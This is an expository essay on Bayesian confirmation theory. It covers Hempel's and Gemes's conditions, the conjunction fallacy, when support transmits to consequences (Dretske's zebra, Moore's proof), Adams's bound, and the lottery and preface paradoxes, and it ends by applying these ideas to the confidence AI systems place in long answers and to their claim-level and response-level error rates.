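In a postscript written in 1964, Hempel expressed general agreement with Carnap's approach, which was to define a numerical degree of confirmation first and derive the yes-or-no concepts from it. Sprenger notes that he also admitted the consistency condition may be too strong. Salmon found him oddly calm about this, and wondered whether Hempel and others had realized how much else had to be given up along with the special consequence condition.

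Huber thinks Carnap's diagnosis is uncharitable, since it has Hempel switch concepts from one condition to the next and leaves his interest in the converse condition unexplained. On Huber's reading, Hempel wanted a hypothesis to be both plausible and informative. These aims conflict because a claim that rules out less is more plausible but less informative. Plausibility therefore passes from a claim to its consequences, while informativeness passes from a claim to the stronger claims that entail it. Hempel found that he could not have both in one concept and gave up informativeness.

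This better explains why Hempel took the converse condition seriously. But it does not justify the special consequence condition as a rule about support, because plausibility in Huber's sense is how credible a claim is given the evidence, not whether the evidence made it more credible.

Huber then combines the two aims. In the simplest version, a hypothesis is acceptable if it was initially no more probable than its negation and the evidence makes it at least as probable as its negation, with a tie allowed in only one of the two comparisons. Evidence always supports a hypothesis it makes acceptable. But like support, acceptability does not always extend to a hypothesis's consequences. If evidence raises A from 0.3 to 0.6 and its consequence B from 0.7 to 0.8, A is acceptable but B is not, because B was initially more probable, and therefore less informative, than its negation.

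Gemes defends the intuition behind the special consequence condition more directly. People use past observations to support a generalization because they want to draw conclusions about cases they have not observed. If the support does not extend to those cases, it is unclear why it matters. Observing that a raven called Abe is black raises the probability of "Abe is black and all other ravens are pink", but gives no reason to believe it. Gemes therefore proposes that evidence *really confirms* a claim only if it raises the probability of the claim and of every part of its content.

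If every consequence counts as part of the content, almost nothing passes this test. Any hypothesis H entails "H or not E", where E is the evidence. That statement is false only if E is true and H is false, so learning E rules out only cases in which the statement was true. Its probability must fall unless E was already certain or makes H certain. In the card example, "the card is the ace of spades or it is red" has a probability of 27/52, or about 0.52, before we learn that the card is black and 1/26, or about 0.04, afterward. The special consequence condition therefore fails for support in almost every case.

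In 1983 Karl Popper and David Miller used the same fact to argue that evidence never gives a hypothesis genuine inductive support. They identified "H or not E" as the part of the hypothesis that goes beyond the evidence, and E always lowers the probability of this part. Richard Jeffrey objected that they had picked the wrong part. If E reports that the first hundred ravens were black, the part of "all ravens are black" that goes beyond E is the claim that the remaining ravens are black.

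Gemes's solution is to define content more narrowly. Roughly, a consequence is part of a claim's content only if the claim has no stronger consequence built from the same basic sentences. "Laura passed or Sophie failed" follows from "Laura and Sophie both passed" but is not part of that claim's content, because "Laura passed" also follows, is stronger and uses no new basic sentences. In Gemes's example, June's daughters Laura and Sophie have taken the bar exam. June's secretary can remember only that either Laura passed or Sophie failed, and June is relieved because this supports the claim that both passed. If each daughter independently had an even chance of passing, the news raises the probability that both passed from 1/4 to 1/3. But it lowers the probability that Sophie passed from 1/2 to 1/3, so it does not really confirm that both passed.

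By definition, evidence really confirms a claim only if it also confirms every part of the claim's content. Some evidence therefore does not really confirm claims that it makes much more probable. Learning that a card is black doubles the probability that it is the ace of spades, but this does not really confirm "ace of spades" if "ace" is part of that claim's content, because black cards are no more likely to be aces than other cards.

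Whether evidence really confirms a claim can also depend on vocabulary. In a language with separate basic sentences for rank and suit, "ace" is part of the content of "ace of spades". In a language with one basic sentence for each of the 52 cards, "ace" is a disjunction of four of them and is not part of that content, so the same news really does confirm "ace of spades". This seems a serious drawback for anyone who wants a general rule. Others keep the definition of support and look for conditions under which support for a claim extends to its consequences. Some of them were prompted by Fred Dretske's example of an animal that looks like a zebra but might be a painted mule.

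### The Linda experiment

Confusing support with probability may also explain a famous error in judgment. In an experiment published in 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an imaginary woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, and as a student she cared about discrimination and social justice and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked people whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second option, which violates monotonicity. Psychologists call this error the *conjunction fallacy*, and language models sometimes make it too.

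Crupi, Fitelson and Tentori (2008), in *Probability, confirmation, and the conjunction fallacy*, develop a suggestion that Sides and colleagues made in 2001. They propose that people who are asked about probability answer a question about support instead. The two questions can have different answers, as some invented figures show. Suppose that among 10,000 women there are 200 bank tellers, 40 of them feminists, and that Linda's description fits 1,000 of the women, including 10 bank tellers, 8 of them feminists. The description lowers the probability of "bank teller" from 2% to 1% and raises the probability of "feminist bank teller" from 0.4% to 0.8%. It therefore supports "feminist bank teller" and counts against "bank teller", although "bank teller" is still more probable. The chess tournament example has the same structure.

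Crupi and colleagues list three conditions that the classic versions of the problem satisfy, and prove that under these conditions the description supports the conjunction more than it supports the single claim. The result holds whichever measure of support one uses. They still regard the answer as a fallacy. On their account, people judge support correctly and then report it as a probability.

The original experiment cannot distinguish this explanation from many others, which imply that people will make the error more often as the added claim becomes more probable, because Linda's being a feminist is both probable and well supported by her description. "Linda is a bank teller and owns an umbrella" would separate probability from support, since the umbrella is very probable but the description doesn't support it. *On the determinants of the conjunction fallacy* (Tentori, Crupi and Russo,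 2013) reports four studies that varied the added claim's probability separately from its support. The results consistently favored support as the explanation.

Jonah Schupbach's *Is the conjunction fallacy tied to probabilistic confirmation?* (2012) reports the main experimental evidence against the proposal. People tended to commit the fallacy in some cases where the three conditions did not hold, and tended not to commit it in some cases where the conditions held. Schupbach concluded that the conditions have at best a weak influence. In *How the conjunction fallacy is tied to probabilistic confirmation* (2012), Tentori and Crupi reply that these results, properly interpreted, do not undermine their proposal, and they add new data. The proposal is compatible with some exceptions, since the conditions can be sufficient for greater support without being necessary for it. Cases in which the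 description supports the conjunction more and people still answer correctly are harder to reconcile with the proposal.

Researchers have proposed other explanations of the conjunction fallacy. Ralph Hertwig and colleagues argued in 2008 that people may interpret the word "and" differently from logicians, in which case many of the supposed errors would not be errors. Tentori and Crupi (2011) dispute this in *On the conjunction fallacy and the meaning of and, yet again*. Fintan Costello and Paul Watts proposed in 2014 that people follow probability theory but with random noise in their judgments. Crupi and Tentori (2016) object in *Noisy probability judgment, the conjunction fallacy, and rationality* that the noise model does not fit the recent experiments on the fallacy. Busemeyer, Wang and colleagues prefer a model that replaces classical probability with the mathematics of quantum theory,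 and deny that the 2013 results count against it.

The four studies by Tentori and colleagues are probably the best evidence for the support explanation, because they varied support directly instead of inferring its role from the classic problems. But the researchers had already proposed the explanation, and Schupbach's exceptions suggest that support is only one of several influences on people's answers.

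## When evidence for a claim does support its consequences

Evidence for a claim often supports what the claim entails. A laboratory result that points to bacterial pneumonia is usually evidence of pneumonia too, and people with good evidence for a scientific theory usually trust some of its untested predictions. But this is not a general rule. *How to Think About Indirect Confirmation* (2023) considers theories that entail two separate hypotheses and concludes that evidence for the theory, or for one of the hypotheses, need not support the other. Several known conditions do guarantee that the support carries over.

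In what follows, A entails B, evidence E supports A, and B is not already certain.

### Three sufficient conditions

Matthew Kotzen's *dragging condition* (2012) requires B to start out less probable than A ends up:

Pr(B) < Pr(A | E).

By monotonicity, if A entails B, then B is at least as probable as A. Evidence that raises A's probability above B's earlier probability must therefore raise B's too. Suppose the probability of pneumonia is 0.50 and a test raises the probability of bacterial pneumonia from 0.30 to 0.60. The probability of pneumonia must then rise to at least 0.60.

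If E makes A firm and B was not firm before, the dragging condition holds, because A ends above the threshold and B started at or below it. So evidence that makes a claim firm can fail to support a consequence only if that consequence was already firm.

The *addition condition* concerns the other ways in which B could be true. It requires that E not lower their probability:

Pr(B and not A | E) ≥ Pr(B and not A).

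If the probability of A rises and that of "B and not A" does not fall, the probability of B must rise, because it is the sum of the two. For example, a symptom might raise the probability of bacterial pneumonia from 0.30 to 0.40 and that of other pneumonia from 0.20 to 0.25. The probability of pneumonia then rises from 0.50 to 0.65, although the dragging condition fails.

Tomoji Shogenji proposed a condition in 2003 that uses the idea of *screening off*. A screens off E from B if E makes no further difference to the probability of B once we know whether A is true. William Roche showed in 2012 that it is enough if E does not lower the probability of B once we know this. When A entails B, B is certain if A is true, so we need to check only the case in which A is false:

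Pr(B | E and not A) ≥ Pr(B | not A).

The probability of B is a weighted average of its probability if A is true, which is 1, and its probability if A is false, which is some lower number q. The weight on 1 is the probability of A. Evidence for A increases that weight, and under this condition it does not reduce q, so the probability of B rises.

Roche and Shogenji, in *Confirmation, Transitivity, and Moore*, compare the three conditions using Kotzen's example of a murder in a mansion. A detective gives a probability of 0.2 to "the butler did it" and 0.9 to "someone on the staff did it". New evidence raises the probability for the butler to 0.3. The dragging condition fails, since 0.9 is more than 0.3. But suppose that, if the butler is innocent, the evidence is irrelevant to whether someone else on the staff did it. Then the probability that someone else on the staff did it, given that the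 butler didn't, is 0.7/0.8, or 0.875, with or without the evidence. (Roche and Shogenji give 7/9, which seems to be a slip.) The screening-off condition holds, and the probability for the staff as a whole rises to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.875, or about 0.91.

The addition condition fails here, because the probability that another member of staff did it falls from 0.70 to about 0.61. Roche and Shogenji prove that the screening-off condition holds whenever the addition condition does, but not the reverse. Neither condition implies the dragging condition or follows from it. Roche and Shogenji prefer the screening-off condition, partly because it is easier to check. It requires knowing only whether E would count against B if A were false, whereas the dragging condition requires estimates of two different probabilities.

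Screening off also works when A makes B more probable without entailing it. If a trustworthy witness says that a playing card is red, the testimony supports both "red" and "heart", since it gives no information about the suit beyond the color. The dragging and addition conditions are unreliable when A does not entail B. Learning that a card is a heart supports "red", and "red" supports "diamond". Both conditions hold, but the evidence rules out "diamond".

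All three conditions must fail for the black card in a full deck, because learning that the card is black does not support "ace". For instance, if the card is not the ace of spades, learning that it is black lowers the probability of an ace from 3/51 to 1/25.

All three can also fail when E does support B. Suppose the detective's evidence raises the probability that the butler did it from 0.2 to 0.6, and slightly lowers the probability that someone else on the staff did it if the butler is innocent, from 0.875 to 0.85. The probability that someone on the staff did it still rises, from 0.90 to 0.94.

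### An exact test

Yablo and Fitelson give a test that is right in every case. It uses the claim "if B then A", which here counts as true unless B is true and A is false. They prove that

rise in B = rise in A − rise in "if B then A",

where a rise is the probability given E minus the probability before, and a fall counts as a negative rise. E therefore supports B exactly when it raises the probability of A by more than it raises the probability of "if B then A".

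This has a quick proof. "If B then A" is false exactly when "B and not A" is true, so the probability of one rises by as much as the other falls. By the addition rule, the rise in B is the rise in A minus the fall in "B and not A".

Learning that the card is black raises the probability that it is the ace of spades by 1/52, from 1/52 to 1/26. The statement "If the card is an ace, it is the ace of spades" is false for three of the 52 cards in the full deck and for one of the 26 black cards, so its probability also rises by 1/52, from 49/52 to 25/26. The change in the probability that the card is an ace is the first rise minus the second, which is 0.

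Kotzen had doubted that anyone would find an interesting condition that was both necessary and sufficient. This one arguably only rearranges the addition rule. Yablo and Fitelson also offer a sufficient condition, that E does not support "if B then A", but this restates the addition condition. Still, their theorem gives how much B's probability changes as well as the direction.

The test depends on how one measures support. Yablo and Fitelson check, for each of five measures, whether E supports B exactly when it supports A more than it supports "if B then A". In the table, H stands for either A or "if B then A".

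| Measure of the support E gives H | If A gets more support, must E support B? | If E supports B, must A get more support? |
|---|---|---|
| Pr(H given E) − Pr(H) | Yes | Yes |
| Pr(H given E) − Pr(H given not E) | Yes | Yes |
| Pr(H given E) / Pr(H) | No | Yes |
| Change in Pr(H) as a share of the largest possible change in that direction | Yes | No |
| Pr(E given H) / Pr(E given not H) | No | No |

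A entails "if B then A", so "if B then A" starts out at least as probable as A. Dividing each final probability by the initial one therefore makes the rise in "if B then A" look smaller relative to the rise in A, and the test becomes too lenient. In the card example, the ratio is 2 for "ace of spades" and only 50/49 for "if ace, then ace of spades", so the test would wrongly count the news as support for "ace". Dividing each rise by how far the probability could have risen makes the test too strict, because "if B then A" has less room to rise.

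### The zebra and the painted mule

*Epistemic Operators* (Dretske, 1970) describes a visitor who sees a striped animal in a zoo pen marked "Zebras". If the animal is a zebra, it is not a mule painted to look like one. But a painted mule would look the same, so the animal's appearance is no evidence that it isn't a painted mule.

Suppose that before looking, the visitor gives a probability of 0.90 to the animal being a zebra, 0.01 to it being a painted mule and 0.09 to it being some other animal. Suppose also that only zebras and painted mules look like zebras.

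| | Before looking | After looking |
|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 0.900 | 0.989 |
| Painted mule | 0.010 | 0.011 |
| Some other animal | 0.090 | 0 |
| Not a painted mule | 0.990 | 0.989 |

The appearance rules out the other animals, and the remaining probabilities grow in proportion, to 0.90/0.91 for a zebra and 0.01/0.91 for a painted mule. The visitor becomes more confident that the animal is a zebra and slightly less confident that it is not a painted mule. The probability of "zebra" rises by 0.089 and that of "if it is not a painted mule, it is a zebra" rises by 0.090, so by Yablo and Fitelson's theorem the probability of "not a painted mule" falls by about 0.001.

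This result depends on how good the disguise is. If only half of painted mules would fool the visitor, seeing a zebra-like animal raises the probability of "not a painted mule" from 0.990 to about 0.994. With these figures, the appearance counts against "not a painted mule" only if the disguise works more than about 91% of the time. In general, evidence supports B when that evidence is less likely if B is false than it is overall.

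Better evidence can support both a claim and its consequence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transmission of Justification and Warrant* (2013) describes Crispin Wright's example of a girl who looks just like Jessica, whose identical twin is called Jocelyn. The girl's face doesn't help rule out Jocelyn, but a passport that identifies her as Jessica supports both "this is Jessica" and "this is not Jocelyn".

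### Closure and transmission

The visitor is still right to be confident that the animal is not a painted mule. At a threshold of 0.95, "not a painted mule" was firm before the visitor looked and is firm afterward. Philosophers distinguish two principles here:

- *Closure:* if someone has justification for believing a claim and knows that it entails another, they have justification for believing the other.
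- *Transmission:* in such a case, they have justification for the other claim because of their justification for the first.

If being justified means having a high enough probability, closure follows from monotonicity, even in the zebra case. Transmission fails in that case because the visitor's justification for ruling out a painted mule comes from background knowledge. Duncan Pritchard points out that visitors know painting mules would be expensive, pointless and easy to detect. An AI system that identifies the animal from a photograph could reasonably report 0.989 for "not a painted mule", but it shouldn't cite the photograph as the reason.

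A rise in the probability of a claim's consequence does not by itself establish transmission. In another of Wright's examples, someone sees Jones kick a ball between two white posts, concludes that Jones has scored a goal, and infers that a game of soccer is taking place. The kick supports both conclusions, but it supports the second whether or not Jones scored. If the referee's assistant had flagged Jones for offside, the kick would no longer show that Jones had scored, but it would still be evidence of a game.

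Transmission does, however, seem to require that the evidence not lower the probability of the consequence. Roche and Shogenji treat the three conditions as transmission principles in this limited sense, since each guarantees that the consequence's probability rises. If a visitor's probability for "not a painted mule" starts at or below the threshold and their probability for "zebra" ends above it, the dragging condition holds, so the appearance must support "not a painted mule". Roche and Shogenji suggest that the appearance could still fail to support it in this case, but no probabilities allow this.

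### Knowledge

Dretske rejects closure itself, the principle that people know whatever they can see to follow from what they know. He thinks visitors know that the animal is a zebra but do not know that it is not a painted mule. A skeptic might use closure to argue that visitors do not know that the animal is a zebra, because they do not know that it is not a painted mule. Someone else might use it to reply that visitors do know that it is not a painted mule, because they know that it is a zebra. Dretske rejects the principle that both arguments assume.

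Dretske defends this mainly by analogy. It may be strange that tomatoes are growing in an apple tree, but it is not strange that physical objects are growing there. If Brenda skipped dessert because she was full, her being full explains why she did not order dessert, but not why she did not order dessert and throw it at the waiter, although the second follows from the first. An explanation covers only the relevant alternatives, roughly those that might really have happened, and Dretske thinks knowledge works the same way. He admits an argument from analogy is weak.

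The zebra figures support only part of Dretske's view. His list of expressions that do not extend to every known consequence includes both "there is evidence to suggest that" and "in relation to our evidence it is probable that". He is right about the first if evidence for a claim is whatever raises its probability. But if "probable" means "above some threshold", he is wrong about the second, because a claim's consequences are at least as probable as the claim itself. It is harder to say which of the two expressions knowledge resembles. Yablo and Fitelson take no position on whether knowledge is closed, but suggest that some apparent failures of closure may really be failures of support. They note that support relates a claim to one piece of evidence, which may not be all the evidence a person has.

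Stine (1976) also holds that visitors can know that the animal is a zebra without having tried paint remover on it. Stine argues that in a normal zoo, they do not need to reject the possibility that it is a disguised mule.

### Hands, illusions and the material world

In *Problems for Dogmatism*, White (2006) uses the same probabilities to argue against *dogmatism*, a theory of perception that James Pryor defends. According to dogmatism, seeing what looks like a hand can justify a person in believing that it is a hand, provided there is no reason to suspect an illusion. The person does not first need justification for ruling out illusions. But a hand is not a plastic replica, so by closure the person is also justified in believing that it is not a replica.

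White objects that this justification cannot come from the experience. A good replica would look like a hand, so the experience makes a replica more probable. Together with monotonicity, this gives

Pr(hand | looks like a hand) ≤ Pr(not a replica | looks like a hand) < Pr(not a replica).

Nobody can end up more confident that something is a hand than they initially were that it was not a replica. White concludes that people need independent justification for ruling out such alternatives. *Probabilistic anti-dogmatism* (2025) compares the dogmatist to someone who argues that a painting looks like the *Mona Lisa*, so it is the *Mona Lisa*, and therefore it is not a forgery.

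The inequality is correct, but it implies only that the person must already have been confident that there was no replica. They could have had that confidence without needing a justification for it. Philosophers disagree about what more is necessary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wright thinks people are entitled to accept some very basic propositions without evidence, such as that there is a material world, while Annalisa Coliva thinks they simply have to assume them.

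That there is a material world was the conclusion of a famous proof by G. E. Moore, who argued in 1939 that here is a hand, and therefore a material world exists. Many philosophers suspect that this fails in the same way as the inference from "zebra" to "not a painted mule". Roche and Shogenji disagree. They suppose that the experience of seeing a hand is the only available evidence, and they show that the screening-off condition then amounts to

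Pr(experience | no material world) ≤ Pr(experience | material world, but no hand here).

If there is no material world, they argue, the experience requires something extraordinary, such as a demon that deceives people into seeing a hand in particular. If there is a material world but no hand here, the cause could be a demon or an object that looks like a hand. The experience is therefore at least as likely in a material world, and it supports the existence of one. By contrast, a painted mule would be sure to look like a zebra, so an animal's looking like a zebra is not evidence that it isn't a painted mule.

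This seems too quick, because it depends on what one imagines as the alternative to a material world. George Berkeley thought that only minds and their ideas exist, and he would have expected experiences of hands to be as common as they are. They would be more common than in a material world with no hand in view, so the condition would fail. The experience would not support either Berkeley's view or the existence of a material world over the other.

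Whether the experience supports the conclusion also depends on what the conclusion is. If Moore had instead concluded "I am not a handless brain in a vat with a hallucination of a hand", his experience would count against that conclusion because, as with the painted mule, he would be certain to have the experience if the conclusion were false.

Even if the experience supports the existence of a material world, the proof may be useless. Roche and Shogenji suspect that many philosophers' worry is that the experience makes "here is a hand" firm only if "there is a material world" is already firm, in which case nobody needs the proof. They add that the simple version of this reasoning has gaps.

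### Support for two claims together

Evidence can support each of two claims without supporting the claim that both are true. In an example from Koscholke (2024), *A New Condition for Agglomeration in Bayesian Confirmation*, learning that a playing card is red doubles the probability that it is a heart and the probability that it is a diamond, but the card cannot be both.

Koscholke lists several conditions under which the support does carry over. One, from Wesley Salmon, is that the claims are independent of each other both before the evidence and given the evidence. The probability of the conjunction is then the product of the two separate probabilities, so if both of them rise, the product rises. Another, from James Hawthorne and Branden Fitelson, is that the evidence would be irrelevant to one claim if the other were true. For claims A and C,

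Pr(A and C | E) = Pr(A | E) × Pr(C | A and E).

If E raises the probability of A and makes no difference to the probability of C given A, it must raise the product.

Koscholke adds a condition that seems to point the wrong way. If evidence supports each of two claims and also supports "neither is true", it must support their conjunction. The reason is that

Pr(A) + Pr(C) = Pr(A or C) + Pr(A and C).

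Support for "neither" lowers the probability of "A or C". Since the sum on the left rises, the probability of "A and C" must rise too. In Salmon's pneumonia example, the test supported each kind of pneumonia but counted against pneumonia itself, so it had to support the patient's having both kinds.

Koscholke generated 10 million probability functions at random and found that, when evidence supported each of two claims, it also supported the claim that both were false about 10% of the time. This figure is only a rough guide to how often doctors or detectives will meet such cases, because real evidence does not come from randomly generated probability functions.

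## Confidence in conjunctions and in conclusions drawn from many premises

By monotonicity, whatever follows from a single claim is at least as probable as that claim. The guarantee is weaker when a conclusion needs several premises, as most do. If two premises each have a probability of 0.9 and are never false together, the probability that both are true is only 0.8, and the conclusion may be true only when both are. With enough premises, each premise can be almost certain while the conclusion is certainly false.

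### Adams's bound

The philosopher Ernest Adams recognized in the 1960s that this loss has a limit. Call 1 minus a claim's probability its *improbability*. *Adams's bound* is the rule that the improbability of a valid argument's conclusion is at most the sum of the improbabilities of its premises. If A₁ to Aₙ together entail C,

1 − Pr(C) ≤ (1 − Pr(A₁)) + … + (1 − Pr(Aₙ)).

C can be false only if at least one premise is false, so the improbability of C is at most the probability that some premise is false. That probability is at most the sum on the right, because the sum includes every case with a false premise and counts cases with several false premises more than once.

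Edgington (1995), in *The Logic of Uncertainty*, uses two broken matches to show how the probabilities of two claims limit the probability that both are true. If the matches are 0.9 and 0.8 long and lie lengthwise in a box of length 1, they must overlap by at least 0.7. Likewise, two claims with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 have at least a 0.7 probability of both being true. In her main example, a student reads that either Dullard or Bright will give the logic lecture, hears from Bright that he won't, concludes that Dullard will, and goes to the pub instead. If each premise is 99% probable, the conclusion is at least 98% probable.

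The premises must entail the conclusion. In another of Edgington's examples, Mary has a 90% chance of outscoring John in a test, and John has an 80% chance of outscoring Sue. Mary must then have at least a 70% chance of outscoring Sue. But if these are instead the chances that Mary beats John and John beats Sue at tennis, they put no lower limit on the chance that Mary beats Sue, because Sue could beat Mary even if Mary beats John and John beats Sue.

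An AI system's credences may obey the bound only approximately. Dragonevskiy extends it to chains of inference in which each step may miss the bound by up to δ. If each of n steps uses at most m extra premises, each with an improbability of at most ε, the final conclusion's improbability exceeds the starting claim's by at most n(mε + δ). For example, if a chain starts from a claim at 0.95 and has ten steps, each with one extra premise at 0.99, and δ is 0.005, the final conclusion should get at least 0.80.

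Dragonevskiy adds that overconfidence in the final conclusion exposes a system to a Dutch book. This claim needs a further assumption, because Adams's bound sets only a minimum for the conclusion's probability. Dullard might be lecturing even if the notice was wrong, so the conclusion can be more probable than either premise. A conjunction, however, cannot be more probable than its least probable part.

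### An answer with 20 claims

Suppose an AI system's answer contains 20 claims, each with a 0.98 probability of being true. The probability that all 20 are true is at least 1 − 20 × 0.02, or 0.60, and at most 0.98. If the claims are independent, it is 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67. The range between the lower and upper bounds widens as the number of claims increases.

| Claims at 0.98 each | Lowest chance that all are true | Chance if independent | Highest chance |
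|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 20 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| 50 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.98 |

The result depends on whether errors occur together. Suppose 100 such answers contain 40 wrong claims, or 2% of the total. If all 40 are in the same two answers, the other 98 answers are entirely correct, but if each is in a different answer, only 60 are. The system's calibration on individual claims is the same in both cases. Wallmann and Kleiter's *Degradation in Probability Logic* studies how extra premises widen the range for several other forms of argument.

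If an argument needs every premise, logic alone cannot raise the minimum probability that Adams's bound gives its conclusion. In 1975, Adams and Levine stated in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences* that some assignment of probabilities always gives the conclusion exactly that minimum. But many arguments still support their conclusion when some premises are false. In their example, a telephone survey of 1,000 people records 629 Democrats. "Exactly 629 are Democrats" depends on all 1,000 reports, so if each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the minimum is zero. "At least 600 are Democrats" is false only if at least 30 of the 629 reports are wrong. On average, 6.29 of them will be, so the chance of 30 or more is at most 6.29/30, or about 21%, even if the errors are related. If the errors are independent, the chance is less than one in a billion.

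Adams and Levine call some arguments "deceptively deductive" because they look like pure logic but are reliable only if errors are independent. Suppose an answer makes 100 claims and cites two sources for each, and each source has a 1% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 100 claims are true is at least 99%. But if one source in each pair copied the other, each claim could have a 1% chance of being false, and if no two claims were ever false at the same time, one of the 100 would always be false.

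### The lottery and the preface

People also accept claims outright, without attaching a number. Three ideas about when to do so seem reasonable:

- Accept any claim that is probable enough.
- Accept whatever follows from the claims you accept, taken together.
- Never accept a contradiction.

Henry Kyburg's *lottery paradox*, first published in 1961, shows that accepting every sufficiently probable claim, along with whatever the accepted claims jointly entail, can lead to contradiction. A fair lottery has a million tickets and one prize, so each ticket has a 0.999999 chance of losing. If that is high enough for acceptance, one should accept that ticket 1 will lose, that ticket 2 will lose, and so on. Together these claims entail that no ticket will win, but one certainly will. Raising the threshold doesn't help, because for any threshold below 1, a large enough lottery produces the same contradiction.

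*The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson, 1965) gives an example that needs no numbers. An author believes every statement in her new book. Readers have found mistakes in her earlier books, so she also believes, and says in the preface, that at least one statement in this one is false. Each belief seems rational, although she knows they cannot all be true. Suppose the book contains 300 independent statements, each with a 0.99 probability of being true. The probability that at least one is false is then about 0.951. If her threshold for accepting a statement is 0.95, she should accept all 300 and also accept that at least one of them is false.

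Makinson tentatively suggested that each of the author's beliefs is rational but the whole set is not. He admitted the perhaps unwelcome consequence that she must change her beliefs to have a rational set. It is hard to see which statement she should give up, since she has good evidence for each one.

### What to give up

Kyburg rejected the second idea, holding that a person can accept each of two claims without accepting their conjunction. He called the insistence on always conjoining them "conjunctivitis". His view keeps the threshold and still allows inference from a single premise, since by monotonicity a conclusion is at least as probable as any one premise that entails it. Hawthorne and Bovens (1999), in *The preface, the lottery, and the logic of belief*, also treat belief as sufficiently high confidence, and use the two paradoxes to work out how belief relates to probability.

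The drawback is that someone can accept every premise of a valid argument but not its conclusion. The claims they accept may also be jointly inconsistent, but this takes many claims when the threshold for acceptance is high. By Adams's bound, the improbabilities of claims that cannot all be true add up to at least 1, so a person who accepts only claims above 0.95 needs more than 20 of them to get a contradiction. Makinson (2012), in *Logical Questions behind the Lottery and Preface Paradoxes*, proposes keeping conjunction as a "lossy" rule, which people may use if they keep track of the possible loss of probability. That seems a sensible policy for an AI system that already has the probabilities.

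Other philosophers reject the first idea, that a high probability is enough. The strictest version allows belief only in what is certain, and Kyburg objected that this would leave people with almost no beliefs about the world. Dana Nelkin argued in 2000 that the odds alone do not make it rational to believe that a lottery ticket will lose. On such a view, people can believe a newspaper's report of the winning number but cannot believe, before the draw, that their own ticket will lose, even if the chance of a misprint is greater than the ticket's one-in-a-million chance of winning. They would then accept the less probable claim and not the more probable one. It is also unclear how this view helps with the preface paradox, since the author's evidence for her statements does not consist only of odds.

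Edgington thinks that degrees of confidence serve most of the purposes people expect belief to serve. For example, a patient has a reason to take a harmless treatment with a 40% success rate without believing that it will work. This view avoids both paradoxes but doesn't settle what a person or an AI system should state as fact.

Hannes Leitgeb's *stability theory*, which he has developed since 2013, still requires a person's accepted claims to be consistent and to include everything that follows from them jointly, but it lets the threshold vary. Everything she accepts must follow from one strongest accepted claim. That claim must be stable, meaning that its probability would stay above 1/2 whatever she learned that was compatible with it. When there are finitely many possibilities, each one the claim leaves open must be more probable than all those it rules out combined. The threshold is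 then the probability of the strongest claim.

Suppose a patient's pneumonia is bacterial with probability 0.70, viral with probability 0.25 and fungal with probability 0.05. "Bacterial or viral" is stable, because even "viral", the less probable of the two, is more probable than "fungal". A doctor with a threshold of 0.95 can therefore accept it. Any other claim that reaches 0.95 must follow from it, because a claim that was false in either the bacterial or the viral case would have a probability of at most 0.75. In the lottery, each ticket is as likely to win as any other, so no claim that rules out a ticket is stable, and nobody can accept that a particular ticket will lose.

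This solution makes acceptance depend on how finely a person divides the possibilities. If the doctor distinguishes ten equally likely viruses, each has a probability of 0.025, and "bacterial or viral" is no longer stable even though its probability hasn't changed. Conversely, someone who considers only whether ticket 1 will win can accept that it will lose.

Long answers raise a further problem. Suppose an AI system makes independent claims, each with confidence 0.98, and treats every combination of true and false claims as a separate possibility. With 34 claims, the chance that all are true is just over 0.50, and the system may accept the entire answer. With 35, the chance is 0.49, and it cannot accept any of the claims. It seems odd that adding one well-supported claim should make all the others unacceptable.

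### Confidence in a claim and in a whole answer

An AI system that asserts without qualification every claim above some probability threshold is like the author in Makinson's preface paradox. If it makes 50 independent claims, each with a 0.98 probability of being true, each claim is reasonable on its own, but there is a 64% chance that at least one is wrong. The system could add that its answer probably contains a mistake without contradicting its confidence in each claim. The danger is greater when a later step uses all the claims as premises. Makinson describes a "quick and dirty" policy of treating every accepted claim as certain until something overturns it. The policy has appealed to some computer scientists, but he considers it foolhardy when probabilities are available.

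*Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) presents CURE, a method that trains a model to divide a long answer into separate claims, assign each a confidence, and use those confidences to choose which claims to keep. This can remove doubtful claims, but it doesn't by itself give the probability that all the remaining claims are true.

OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* gives error rates for four models from 2024 and 2025, both for claims and for whole responses. The last column can be calculated from the others.

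| Model | Wrong claims | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response | Wrong claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 0.34 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 0.63 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 1.12 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 1.01 |

If errors were independent and every gpt-5-thinking response had the average number of claims, about 29% of responses would contain an error. The reported rate of 4.8% is much lower, partly because it counts only major errors. Errors may also cluster in a few responses, but how much each effect contributes can't be determined from these figures.

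OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* notes that error rates are far lower for claims than for responses, because most responses contain many claims. For the model's system card, which describes its safety testing, OpenAI used a language model with web access to check answers to prompts that resembled real ChatGPT conversations. Aigazine reports that 0.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were wrong, while 5.8% of its responses contained a major error. For GPT-5 Thinking, the figures were 1.1% and 7.3%, so the response rate was almost seven times the claim rate. In the earlier test, the two rates were nearly equal. The tests may have differed in several ways, but a reader cannot infer one rate from the other.

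A single confidence figure for a long answer is also ambiguous. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) points out that one answer can mix well-supported facts, guesses and errors, so it audits model-written biographies claim by claim. It also finds that switching between equivalent prompts can move a model's confidence across a threshold, so rewording a question could change what a system asserts.

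*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) averages the confidence scores of an answer's claims and compares the result with their average accuracy grade. Using the lowest claim score instead reduced the correlation by 0.10 to 0.17, which is unsurprising because one doubtful claim has little effect on the average accuracy of a long answer. But the average confidence does not estimate the chance that every claim is true, because it is 0.98 whether an answer has 20 claims at 0.98 each or 50. The study suggests that the minimum may be preferable in high-risk uses, where catching any unsupported claim matters more.

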